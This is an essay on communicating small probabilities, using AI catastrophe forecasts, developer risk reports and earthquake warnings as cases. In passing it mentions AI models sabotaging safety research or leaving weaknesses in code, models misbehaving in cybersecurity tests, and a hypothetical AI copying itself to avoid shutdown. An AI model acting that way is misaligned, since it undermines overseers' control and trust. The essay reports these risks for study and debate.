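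Hembroff and colleagues treat the stronger reaction as a mistake, but it may have been reasonable. About one in eight American women develops breast cancer at some point, and someone who had that baseline in mind would have good reason to worry about a doubling. Respondents had to supply their own baseline, and the one used in the question was far lower than most people would guess. When the same survey described a *lower* risk of heart disease, the format made no difference, possibly because the numbers were close to what people already assumed. The best-known case of a doubled risk causing alarm is Britain's 1995 warning about contraceptive pills.

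Ratios also make precautions more attractive. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 2,978 people whether they would take statins that cut a ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to about 4.2%. Of those shown this as a relative reduction of 30%, 74% chose the pills, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups shown absolute formats. The gap remained regardless of how much importance people had given to heart disease, the cost and the nuisance of a daily pill.

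A writer can bias a comparison by giving a relative change for one side and an absolute figure for the other. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) calls this mismatched reporting. In one of its examples, an American task force described the benefit of a bowel examination as a 59% lower risk of death and the harm as a perforation in 1 of every 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. An article on AI could do the same by reporting a risk as a fivefold rise in epidemics and a benefit in percentage points, or by reporting the benefit as a ratio and the risk in percentage points.

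Giving the baseline and leaving readers to apply the ratio doesn't work well either. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which only 28% of patients could work out the absolute benefit of a medicine from a baseline and a relative change. In the BBC experiment, readers who had seen 19 in 100 and 9 in 100 most often gave the relative reduction as 10%, which is the difference in percentage points, though the question was ambiguous. It is safer to print both absolute risks, followed by the ratio if it adds anything.

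The ratio is useful when forecasters disagree about the baseline but agree about the relative change. If one puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.01% and another at 1%, and both think that some AI capability would triple it, the ratio is the only estimate they share. Readers still need to know how far apart the baselines are.

### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

The biology experts' baseline can be written as 0.3%, 3 in 1,000 or about 1 in 333. Counts such as 3 in 1,000 help most when a reader has to combine several numbers. Psychologists recommend doing this with natural frequencies, which are counts of the different kinds of case within one representative group.

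*Chances and risks in medical risk communication* (Hoffrage and Koller, 2015) describes a survey of 100 American physicians. The physicians learned that 1% of women in a certain group have breast cancer, that screening detects 80% of the cancers, and that 10% of the women without cancer also test positive. Ninety-five of them concluded that a woman with a positive result had a 70% to 80% chance of having cancer.

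Expressed in natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or 7.5%, have cancer. Across several studies, this format raised the share of correct conclusions from perhaps 15% or 20% to about 50%.

The same format works for conditional forecasts about AI. Suppose there was a 10% chance that AI would match the top virology team by early 2026. Out of 10,000 possible versions of the world, AI would match the team in 1,000, and 15 of those would have a major epidemic in 2028. AI would fall short in the other 9,000, and 15 of those would also have one. Readers can see that an epidemic is much more likely if AI matches the team, but that half of the epidemics happen when it doesn't. Unlike counts of patients, these numbers are estimates. Readers can mistake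 "15 in 1,000" for a record of past cases, so the writer should say whose judgement it is.

For a single risk, the choice between percentages and counts matters less. In the statin trial by Carling and colleagues, 86% of people shown natural frequencies said they understood the information well, compared with 73% of those shown only the absolute reduction. But the two groups chose the pills about equally often.

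The form "1 in X" is harder to defend because it can make a risk seem larger. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found that people judged a 1 in 200 chance of having a child with Down's syndrome to be larger than the equal chance of 5 in 1,000. Perhaps "1 in 200" makes it easier to imagine being the one affected. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) confirmed the effect in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* but found it to be modest.

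A bigger problem with "1 in X" is that the denominator changes from one risk to the next, so the larger number belongs to the smaller risk. Grimes and Snively (1999), in *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks*, asked women which of two risks was greater. 73% answered correctly when the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112.

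Large denominators can also make a risk look bigger, because people pay too much attention to the number of victims. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100.

Two risks that a reader has to compare are therefore best written as whole numbers over the same denominator. The epidemic forecasts become 3 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000. If the same forecasts were written as "1 in 333" and "1 in 67", a reader would have to divide to see that the second is five times the first.

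### One year or many

The same danger looks larger when its probability is given for a longer period. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told one group of people that a single car trip carried a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. They told another group that 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, carried a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of a disabling injury. In the group with the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who saw the figures for one trip. The study measured intentions, which people often fail to act on.

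Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* that people who read the probability of a flood over 30 years saw more danger in flooding than those who read the probability for one year.

Readers are poor at converting a yearly risk into a risk over many years. *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1990) found that people tended to underestimate how quickly the risk of pregnancy builds up over years of using a contraceptive. If the risk is 5% each year, it is about 40% over ten years.

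A writer should therefore do the conversion only where the forecast supports it. The biology experts gave probabilities only for 2028. Turning their 1.5% into a 14% risk over ten years assumes the annual risk stays the same through 2037, which the experts never said. Anyone who publishes the 14% should present that assumption as their own.

Writers can choose a short period to reassure readers or a long one to alarm them, so it is best to lead with the period the forecasters were asked about. A second figure should cover the period relevant to the decision. For a government considering a 30-year investment in disease surveillance, the risk over 30 years is more useful than the risk for next year, even though it depends on more assumptions.

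### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Readers turn probability words into numbers, and different readers choose different numbers for the same word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from IPCC reports. Their interpretations varied widely and were often much closer to 50% than the defined ranges, even when they could consult the definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the word in each sentence brought interpretations closer to the panel's definitions. A later study by Budescu and others found much the same in 24 countries.

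People can greatly overestimate a very small risk when it is described with a word instead of a number. Under European guidelines, a medicine's side effect is "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told people taking statins about a possible side effect, inflammation of the pancreas, that affects 0.04% of patients. Those who read that it was rare put their chance of getting it at 18% on average, which is 450 times too high. Those who read the percentage put it at 2.1% on average, which is still about 50 times too high.

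How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. But *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) found that people read a word as a lower probability when they already thought the event was uncommon. Human extinction would be extremely severe and has never happened, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger for a given reader of "a low risk of extinction".

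Two phrases can suggest the same probability but lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, described a migraine patient considering a new treatment. People took "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" to mean about the same chance that it would help, roughly 30%. But about nine in ten recommended the treatment after reading that there was "some possibility" it would work, compared with about a third after reading that this was "quite uncertain".

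"A small chance" draws attention to the event happening, and "unlikely" to it not happening. Two writers may both have 2% in mind, but the one who writes that there is a small chance of AI causing a catastrophe gives readers a reason to act, while the one who writes that a catastrophe is unlikely gives them a reason not to. If both add "about 2%", readers can see that the writers agree, though the choice of phrase may still influence them.

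### "Very low" in developers' risk reports

AI companies use such words for the most serious risks their models pose. Anthropic's documents are a useful example because the company publishes its ratings regularly. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of AI models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 extended the ratings to four dangers:

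| Danger | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

A reader can infer that Anthropic was more worried about novel weapons than about the other three dangers. The phrase "very low but not negligible" leaves unclear whether anyone should act, since "very low" suggests that nobody needs to and "not negligible" suggests that somebody should. The summary table gives no numbers for its ratings, so a reader cannot tell from it whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

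That difference matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, a term Anthropic uses for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for an event that would kill everyone puts each person's risk at ten times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for risks to the public, even though most people would call that probability very low.

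For sabotage, the rating covers actions that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as corrupting safety research or leaving weaknesses in computer code, rather than the catastrophe itself. Anthropic says it prioritizes sabotage that could cause a very large increase in that likelihood, such as "a 50%+ proportional increase". The reader doesn't have the baseline for this ratio. The report then puts the expected harm of such sabotage at about half that of the catastrophe itself, which only makes sense relative to that baseline.

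The ratings also apply only to the models and safeguards a company has when it makes the assessment, not to those it builds later. So Evan Hubinger, who helped review the pilot report inside Anthropic, could call the risk from current models low and still put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Someone who read "very low" as Anthropic's view of the danger from AI in general would have misunderstood the rating.

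Anthropic raised one of the ratings in the summer of 2026. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), which describes tests run before release, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the same change from the company's latest risk report.

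Readers can tell that Anthropic had become more worried, but not by how much. The estimate may have doubled or risen a hundredfold. Or the company's best guess may have hardly moved while it began to take worse possibilities more seriously. Even a pair of very rough numbers would distinguish these cases.

Words also make it hard to check an argument that combines several pieces of evidence. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. It rests on four supporting claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether these together justify "very unlikely" depends on how strong each piece of evidence is and how much the pieces overlap. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each piece alone would cut the odds to a third. The probability falls to about 1.2% if the four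 pieces are independent, but only to 25% if they all reflect the same underlying fact.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's ratings of the risk from automated research and development, the danger that AI accelerates technical progress beyond what people can manage. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was "low", but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's agreement carries some weight because it had access to extensive non-public information. But two organisations that agree on the word "low" may still have in mind probabilities that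 differ by a factor of ten.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic's November judgement that the misalignment risk of its latest model was still low, but described borderline ratings of this kind as "ultimately a function of vibes". A company could fairly object that a figure such as "0.37%" would come from the same judgement as a verbal rating and only look more scientific. The objection is much weaker against a statement such as "we think the chance is below 1 in 1,000 over the next year", which outsiders could dispute and compare with the next report.

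### Comparisons with familiar risks

Comparing a small risk with a familiar one can give readers a sense of scale that a percentage alone does not. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at an average of about 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) a year. That is close to a British construction worker's yearly risk of dying at work at the turn of the century, 1 in 21,000.

The comparison is accurate for one person's risk of dying but misleading about the risk to society. Construction accidents kill a few people at a time and the industry can learn from each one, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) found that people's concern about a hazard depends on more than the expected number of deaths, and is greater when they dread the hazard, cannot control it or think it could kill many people at once. Many readers will therefore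 see a comparison that matches only the probability as an attempt to play down the danger.

In The New York Times in 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared the risk from AI to boarding an aircraft when half of its engineers think there is a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. They took the figure from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The comparison conveys that everyone would share the same fate, but it makes the danger seem much more immediate, because a flight lasts hours and the survey question had no deadline. Aircraft engineers can also draw on records of thousands of earlier flights, whereas the AI researchers were giving opinions about something that has never happened.

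Comparisons can also lead readers to confuse the probability of an event with their own risk. A 0.3% chance of an epidemic in a given year is far higher than anyone's chance of being killed by lightning, but it isn't a 0.3% chance of dying. If the epidemic killed exactly 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people, an average person's risk of dying in it that year would be about 1 in 27 million. A deadlier epidemic would raise that risk. The 0.3% figure can be compared with the chance of another disaster, but a comparison with lightning deaths requires the personal risk.

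Coin tosses avoid most of these problems, because people don't associate them with death, blame or choice. The experts' 0.3% is slightly less likely than getting eight heads in a row (0.4%), and their 1.5% is about as likely as six in a row. The comparison doesn't show how bad the epidemic would be, so the writer has to say that separately.

### Rewriting a headline

TIME's headline for its report on the biology experts' forecasts was roughly "AI could make pandemics five times more likely." The headline gives a ratio but leaves out almost everything readers need to interpret it. It says "could" without stating the condition, which was a particular score on a virology test. Some readers will also take "five times more likely" to mean six times as likely, and "five times as likely" avoids that confusion.

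The word "pandemics" is also wrong, because the experts were asked only about epidemics that people cause, and most pandemics have natural origins. Samotsvety's forecast of a 22% chance per decade of a pandemic killing a million people in a year equals about 2.5% a year. If the yearly risk from natural causes is also 2.5%, raising the human-caused risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would increase the total from about 2.8% to 4%, making major epidemics of all kinds about 1.4 times as likely.

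A better version names the event, the year and the people who made the forecast, and gives both risks with the same denominator. "Typical" stands for the median:

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 biology and biosecurity specialists, the typical expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 3 in 1,000. The typical estimate was 15 in 1,000 for a scenario in which AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory-troubleshooting test by early 2026.

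## Saying how well founded the number is

An insurer can support a 10% estimate for sprinkler failure with records of past fires, but a researcher who gives the same estimate for an AI catastrophe has no such records. Because the two numbers look the same, the writer has to say what each is based on.

A probability describes the balance between possible outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, to a coin you think is biased when you have no idea which way, and to an unknown process whose results a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. He sees nothing wrong with using the same number for all three, because anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask, although that isn't true of people who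 read the number in a newspaper.

A well-founded estimate usually moves less when new evidence arrives. Suppose one insurer's 10% comes from 100 sprinkler failures in 1,000 fires, and another's from one failure in ten fires. If the sprinklers fail in the next fire too, the first insurer's figure rises to 10.1% and the second's to 18%. How far an estimate might move matters to anyone who can wait for more evidence, pay for a study or choose a policy that is easy to reverse.

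### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too poorly founded for governments to use at all. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024 and republished in October 2026. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and none of these works for extinction from AI.

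Past cases are useful for estimating a risk to the extent that the same process produces both. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is good enough for their purposes. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn anything from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

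A theory can make up for a lack of past cases when the system is purely physical. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much energy would darken the skies. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has equations for those. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

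The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, without quantitative models.

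A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe about small risks, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

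That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. So researchers can test for this bias by asking many questions about rare events. The stronger part of the argument is that they can't show that skill at those questions carries over to forecasting human extinction.

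Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible if it then happens, which makes it safer to err on the high side. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Their essay is therefore good evidence that the estimates are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they are too high. In the same tournament, both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

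The burden of proof comes from the principle that a state owes an explanation to the people its restrictions make worse off. A company that has to stop releasing its models openly could reasonably reject "some experts feel the risk is 10%" as an explanation.

The essay still supports forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, if the questions are precise. The pair's preface to the 2026 version, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, mentions that Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. LEAP's forecasts include the estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, which are the kind the essay rejects. The pair add that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They want policymakers to realise that such estimates, unlike nearly all the other forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated method.

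### The replies

A government that refuses to consider a probability still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the risk of a $1 trillion epidemic. The precaution is worth its cost only if the risk is above 2% a year, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. This is true even if nobody has written the number down, but writing it down lets critics challenge it.

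Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a judgement of this kind themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought that policies should also be beneficial on balance if the risk is high. This seems right, and cheap precautions may well pass both tests. An expensive policy that helps only if the risk is high fails the first test, and a government can't decide whether to adopt it anyway without some view of how likely a high risk is.

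The most direct reply came from the podcaster Liron Shapira within about a week of publication. The notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) call the essay a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian reasoning. In *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, Shapira repeated the point in August 2026 to Eli Goldfine, who expected superintelligence by 2032 but saw no way to form a starting probability of doom. Shapira, whose own figure is 50%, answered that people could say the same about anything. This is a good reply to Goldfine but largely fails to address the essay, which accepts that people can give probabilities to unique events and approvingly cites Alexander's defence of doing so. The essay objects to basing public policy on them. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* comes closer to the policy question. It answers a later essay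 by the same pair and disputes that governments can treat "speculative risk" as a separate category and then give it low priority.

People also disagree about what the disagreement means. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless", and so we can learn little about the world from them. But Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which implies that some predictions are better than others. The spread is useful when someone finds out what causes it. In the 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues, much of the gap between concerned participants and sceptics was about timing, so evidence about timing should narrow it.

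The critics' case is strongest against a bare number that serves as the main reason for an expensive or coercive policy, especially if another group of competent forecasters would have given a number a hundred times lower. The replies are strongest where the decision would be the same for every estimate that informed people defend. In *We're all going to die?*, hegemon takes a middle position, accepting percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence and are not odds like those of a lottery. That is reasonable, but the writer then has to make sure that everyone understands this.

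### Confidence as a separate statement

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. With the second remark, Hinton indicated how confident he was in the number, which a listener couldn't have learned from the 10% alone.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and has been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting process is, though a listener can also treat it as the chance of sun. When the forecast is itself a probability, the forecast and its reliability are two separate numbers, because a forecaster can say "1%" with or without a record showing that such forecasts are reliable.

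No such record exists for AI catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues instead tried to build confidence from the parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Even for a small fragment with seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubt that developers could reach such levels for claims about the future.

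In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts two further questions: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is then 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. If you go by the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3, the evidence for divided by the total evidence.

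An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might assign 0.25 to the case for catastrophe, 0.75 to the case against and nothing to ignorance. Another might assign 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance, which also gives 25%. If new evidence moved 0.002 from ignorance to the case for catastrophe, the second expert's probability would double to 50%. The same shift would leave an expert with 0.2 for, 0.6 against and 0.2 on ignorance at about 25%.

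The arithmetic is hard for experts who are already guessing. Few could say whether their evidence amounts to 0.001 or 0.003, and Lohn concedes that different rules for combining experts' answers can give strange and varied results. The two questions are still worth asking, even if experts answer them in words rather than numbers.

A range is the most common way to show uncertainty, but it needs a label explaining what it represents. "0.1% to 10%" might mean the middle half of a panel's answers, the values that one forecaster finds defensible, or a statistical interval calculated from data. A panel's range may be narrow only because its members have read the same papers.

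The estimate should also state what precautions it assumes. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter at AI Snake Oil, pointed out that scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no equivalent baseline, because people create it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway so they can sell it. This makes "the risk if we do nothing" too vague to estimate. But a forecaster can still compare two named policies, so Sharpe goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

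Lastly, a forecaster can say what evidence would change the estimate and by how much. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser count this as one of three dimensions of confidence, along with the quality of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite their work, think AI extinction forecasts do badly on the other two. By the law of total probability, the possible revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. So a forecaster at 1% who would move to 3% after some alarming finding and to 0.5% without it must give the finding a 20% chance.

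### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may hold back such details for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust, one of them on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as the 1,484,000 people unemployed in the UK. Some saw only the number. Others saw it with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others saw it with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

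| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

These are average ratings, and higher scores mean more trust. The small drop in trust with a range could be due to chance, but the drop with the vague caveat is clear. In a second experiment, the caveat again lowered trust in the number but not in the writers.

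In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. The statistic was that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Adding the range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. Vague caveats could lower both. In a further study of 2,309 people in the UK, ranges had just as little effect on trust when the numbers were projections of future deaths, which are closer to a forecast about AI.

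Other results are less encouraging. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing projected Covid deaths given as a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* also reviews earlier research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

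An honest range for the probability of extinction from AI could easily run from 0.01% to 20%, which is far wider than any range in the unemployment or hospital texts. Readers may not grasp that width from the numbers alone. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not clearly change. A writer with a very wide range should therefore also say in words that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Unlike the caveat in the experiments, this wording gives the size of the uncertainty. Readers might still trust the estimate somewhat less, which is appropriate because it is a guess and not a count.

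### What official bodies do

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, has a manual called *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019). It distinguishes eight ways to express uncertainty in an assessment, ranging from an unqualified conclusion, through a description of the sources of uncertainty, to a precise probability or a full probability distribution. One of the eight is "inconclusive", so the authority's scientists don't have to produce a number when they have no basis for one. The manual gives separate advice for three kinds of audience, from general readers to technical specialists. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin, and call for more research on how to explain subjective probabilities to laypeople, which is the main difficulty with AI forecasts.

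The IPCC describes likelihood with terms such as "unlikely", and separately rates its confidence, from "very low" to "very high", by the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. On the likelihood scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would be "exceptionally unlikely", the term for anything below 1%. Because the evidence is limited and the experts disagree, the finding would also have to carry "low confidence". Without that label, a reader might well consider the question settled.

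The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international group of experts, describes how experts disagree about loss of control instead of averaging their views. Some find such scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. This avoids false precision, but a government can't compare "likely enough to deserve attention" with the cost of a precaution. Adding the range of the experts' probabilities would help, as long as the report keeps its description of the disagreement next to the range.

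### Two ways to write 1%

The two statements below are invented. The first is well founded, so it can open with the number and keep the explanation short:

About 1% of factories of this type are likely to have a serious fire next year. Last year 200 of the 20,000 in the insurer's records had one, which gives a 95% range of about 0.9% to 1.1%. Confidence is high because the factories and the safety rules have hardly changed. Ten more fires last year would have raised the estimate to only 1.05%.

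The second is poorly founded. People often copy only the first sentence of a forecast, so that sentence has to make clear that the number is a judgement:

Twelve forecasters guess that AI has roughly a 1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2035 if current laws stay in place. Their individual estimates ranged from 0.01% to 15% before they agreed on this figure. They have little evidence, know of no comparable past cases or tested model, and have low confidence in the estimate. They would raise the estimate to 3% if independent evaluators found by the end of 2027 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and would lower it to 0.5% otherwise. They put the chance of such a finding at 20%.

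## How earthquake, asteroid and medicine warnings handle a small but raised risk

Seismologists, astronomers and drug regulators have had to tell the public that a danger had become much more likely but was still improbable. They had far better data than anyone has about AI catastrophe, yet some of their warnings and reassurances went badly wrong.

### How small earthquakes raise the risk of a large one

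In March 2009, more than 50 small earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 4.8, struck near Bombay Beach in California, within a few kilometres of the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Jordan and Jones, who both served on the state's earthquake council, describe its response in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2010). A long-term model gave that part of the fault a 24% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within 30 years, or about 1 in 10,000 over any four days. Within hours of the largest shock, the council put the chance at 1% to 5% over the next several days. That was 100 to 500 times the usual risk, but it still left at least a 95% chance that no such earthquake would follow, and none did.

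An earthquake changes the forces on nearby faults and can trigger more earthquakes. Most of these are smaller, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, but a few are larger. Suppose a magnitude 5 earthquake has a 5% chance of triggering another of at least magnitude 5 within a few days. Its chance of triggering one of at least magnitude 7 is then about a hundred times lower, or 1 in 2,000. If the usual chance over the same days is 1 in 200,000, the first earthquake has raised the risk about a hundredfold, but it is still far below 1%. The extra risk fades quickly, because the rate of triggered earthquakes falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first one.

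Worldwide, fewer than 10% of earthquakes precede a larger one within three days and 10 kilometres, and fewer than half of large earthquakes have such a foreshock. Sounding an alarm after every small earthquake would therefore produce mostly false alarms and still miss most large earthquakes.

### What officials told L'Aquila

Small earthquakes became more frequent around the Italian city of L'Aquila in January 2009, and some schools evacuated their pupils. A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, added to public fear by predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements. At least two of his predictions were false alarms.

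Officials responded that nobody had a validated method of predicting earthquakes, that such swarms were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. On 31 March the government's Major Risks Commission met in L'Aquila. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the commission concluded there was no reason to consider the small shocks "a sure precursor of a strong event". Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had gone further, telling a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the shocks were steadily releasing energy.

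A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 in the morning on 6 April. It killed 309 people and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable.

The commission's conclusion was defensible, because a swarm is not a sure sign of a large earthquake. But as Jordan and Jones point out, many people took the official statements to mean that the danger had not increased, and few seismologists would have agreed with that. The statements described the absolute risk as "small" but left out that it was higher than in a normal week. The claim about energy was wrong as reassurance. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases roughly 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, the largest shock before the night of the disaster, so a few hundred small shocks could not have released enough energy to prevent it.

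Officials also answered the wrong question. They responded to Giuliani's claim that an earthquake was coming by saying that nobody could know that, but residents needed to know whether to do anything differently that week. Suppose that moving 70,000 people out of the city for a week would have cost $1,000 each and prevented 300 deaths. At $10 million per death, evacuating would be worthwhile only if the probability of the earthquake were above about 2.3%. Short-term probabilities of large earthquakes are typically below 1% a day, so an evacuation would have been hard to justify. But spending a night outdoors after a strong shock, as many local families traditionally did, takes little effort and makes sense at a far lower probability.

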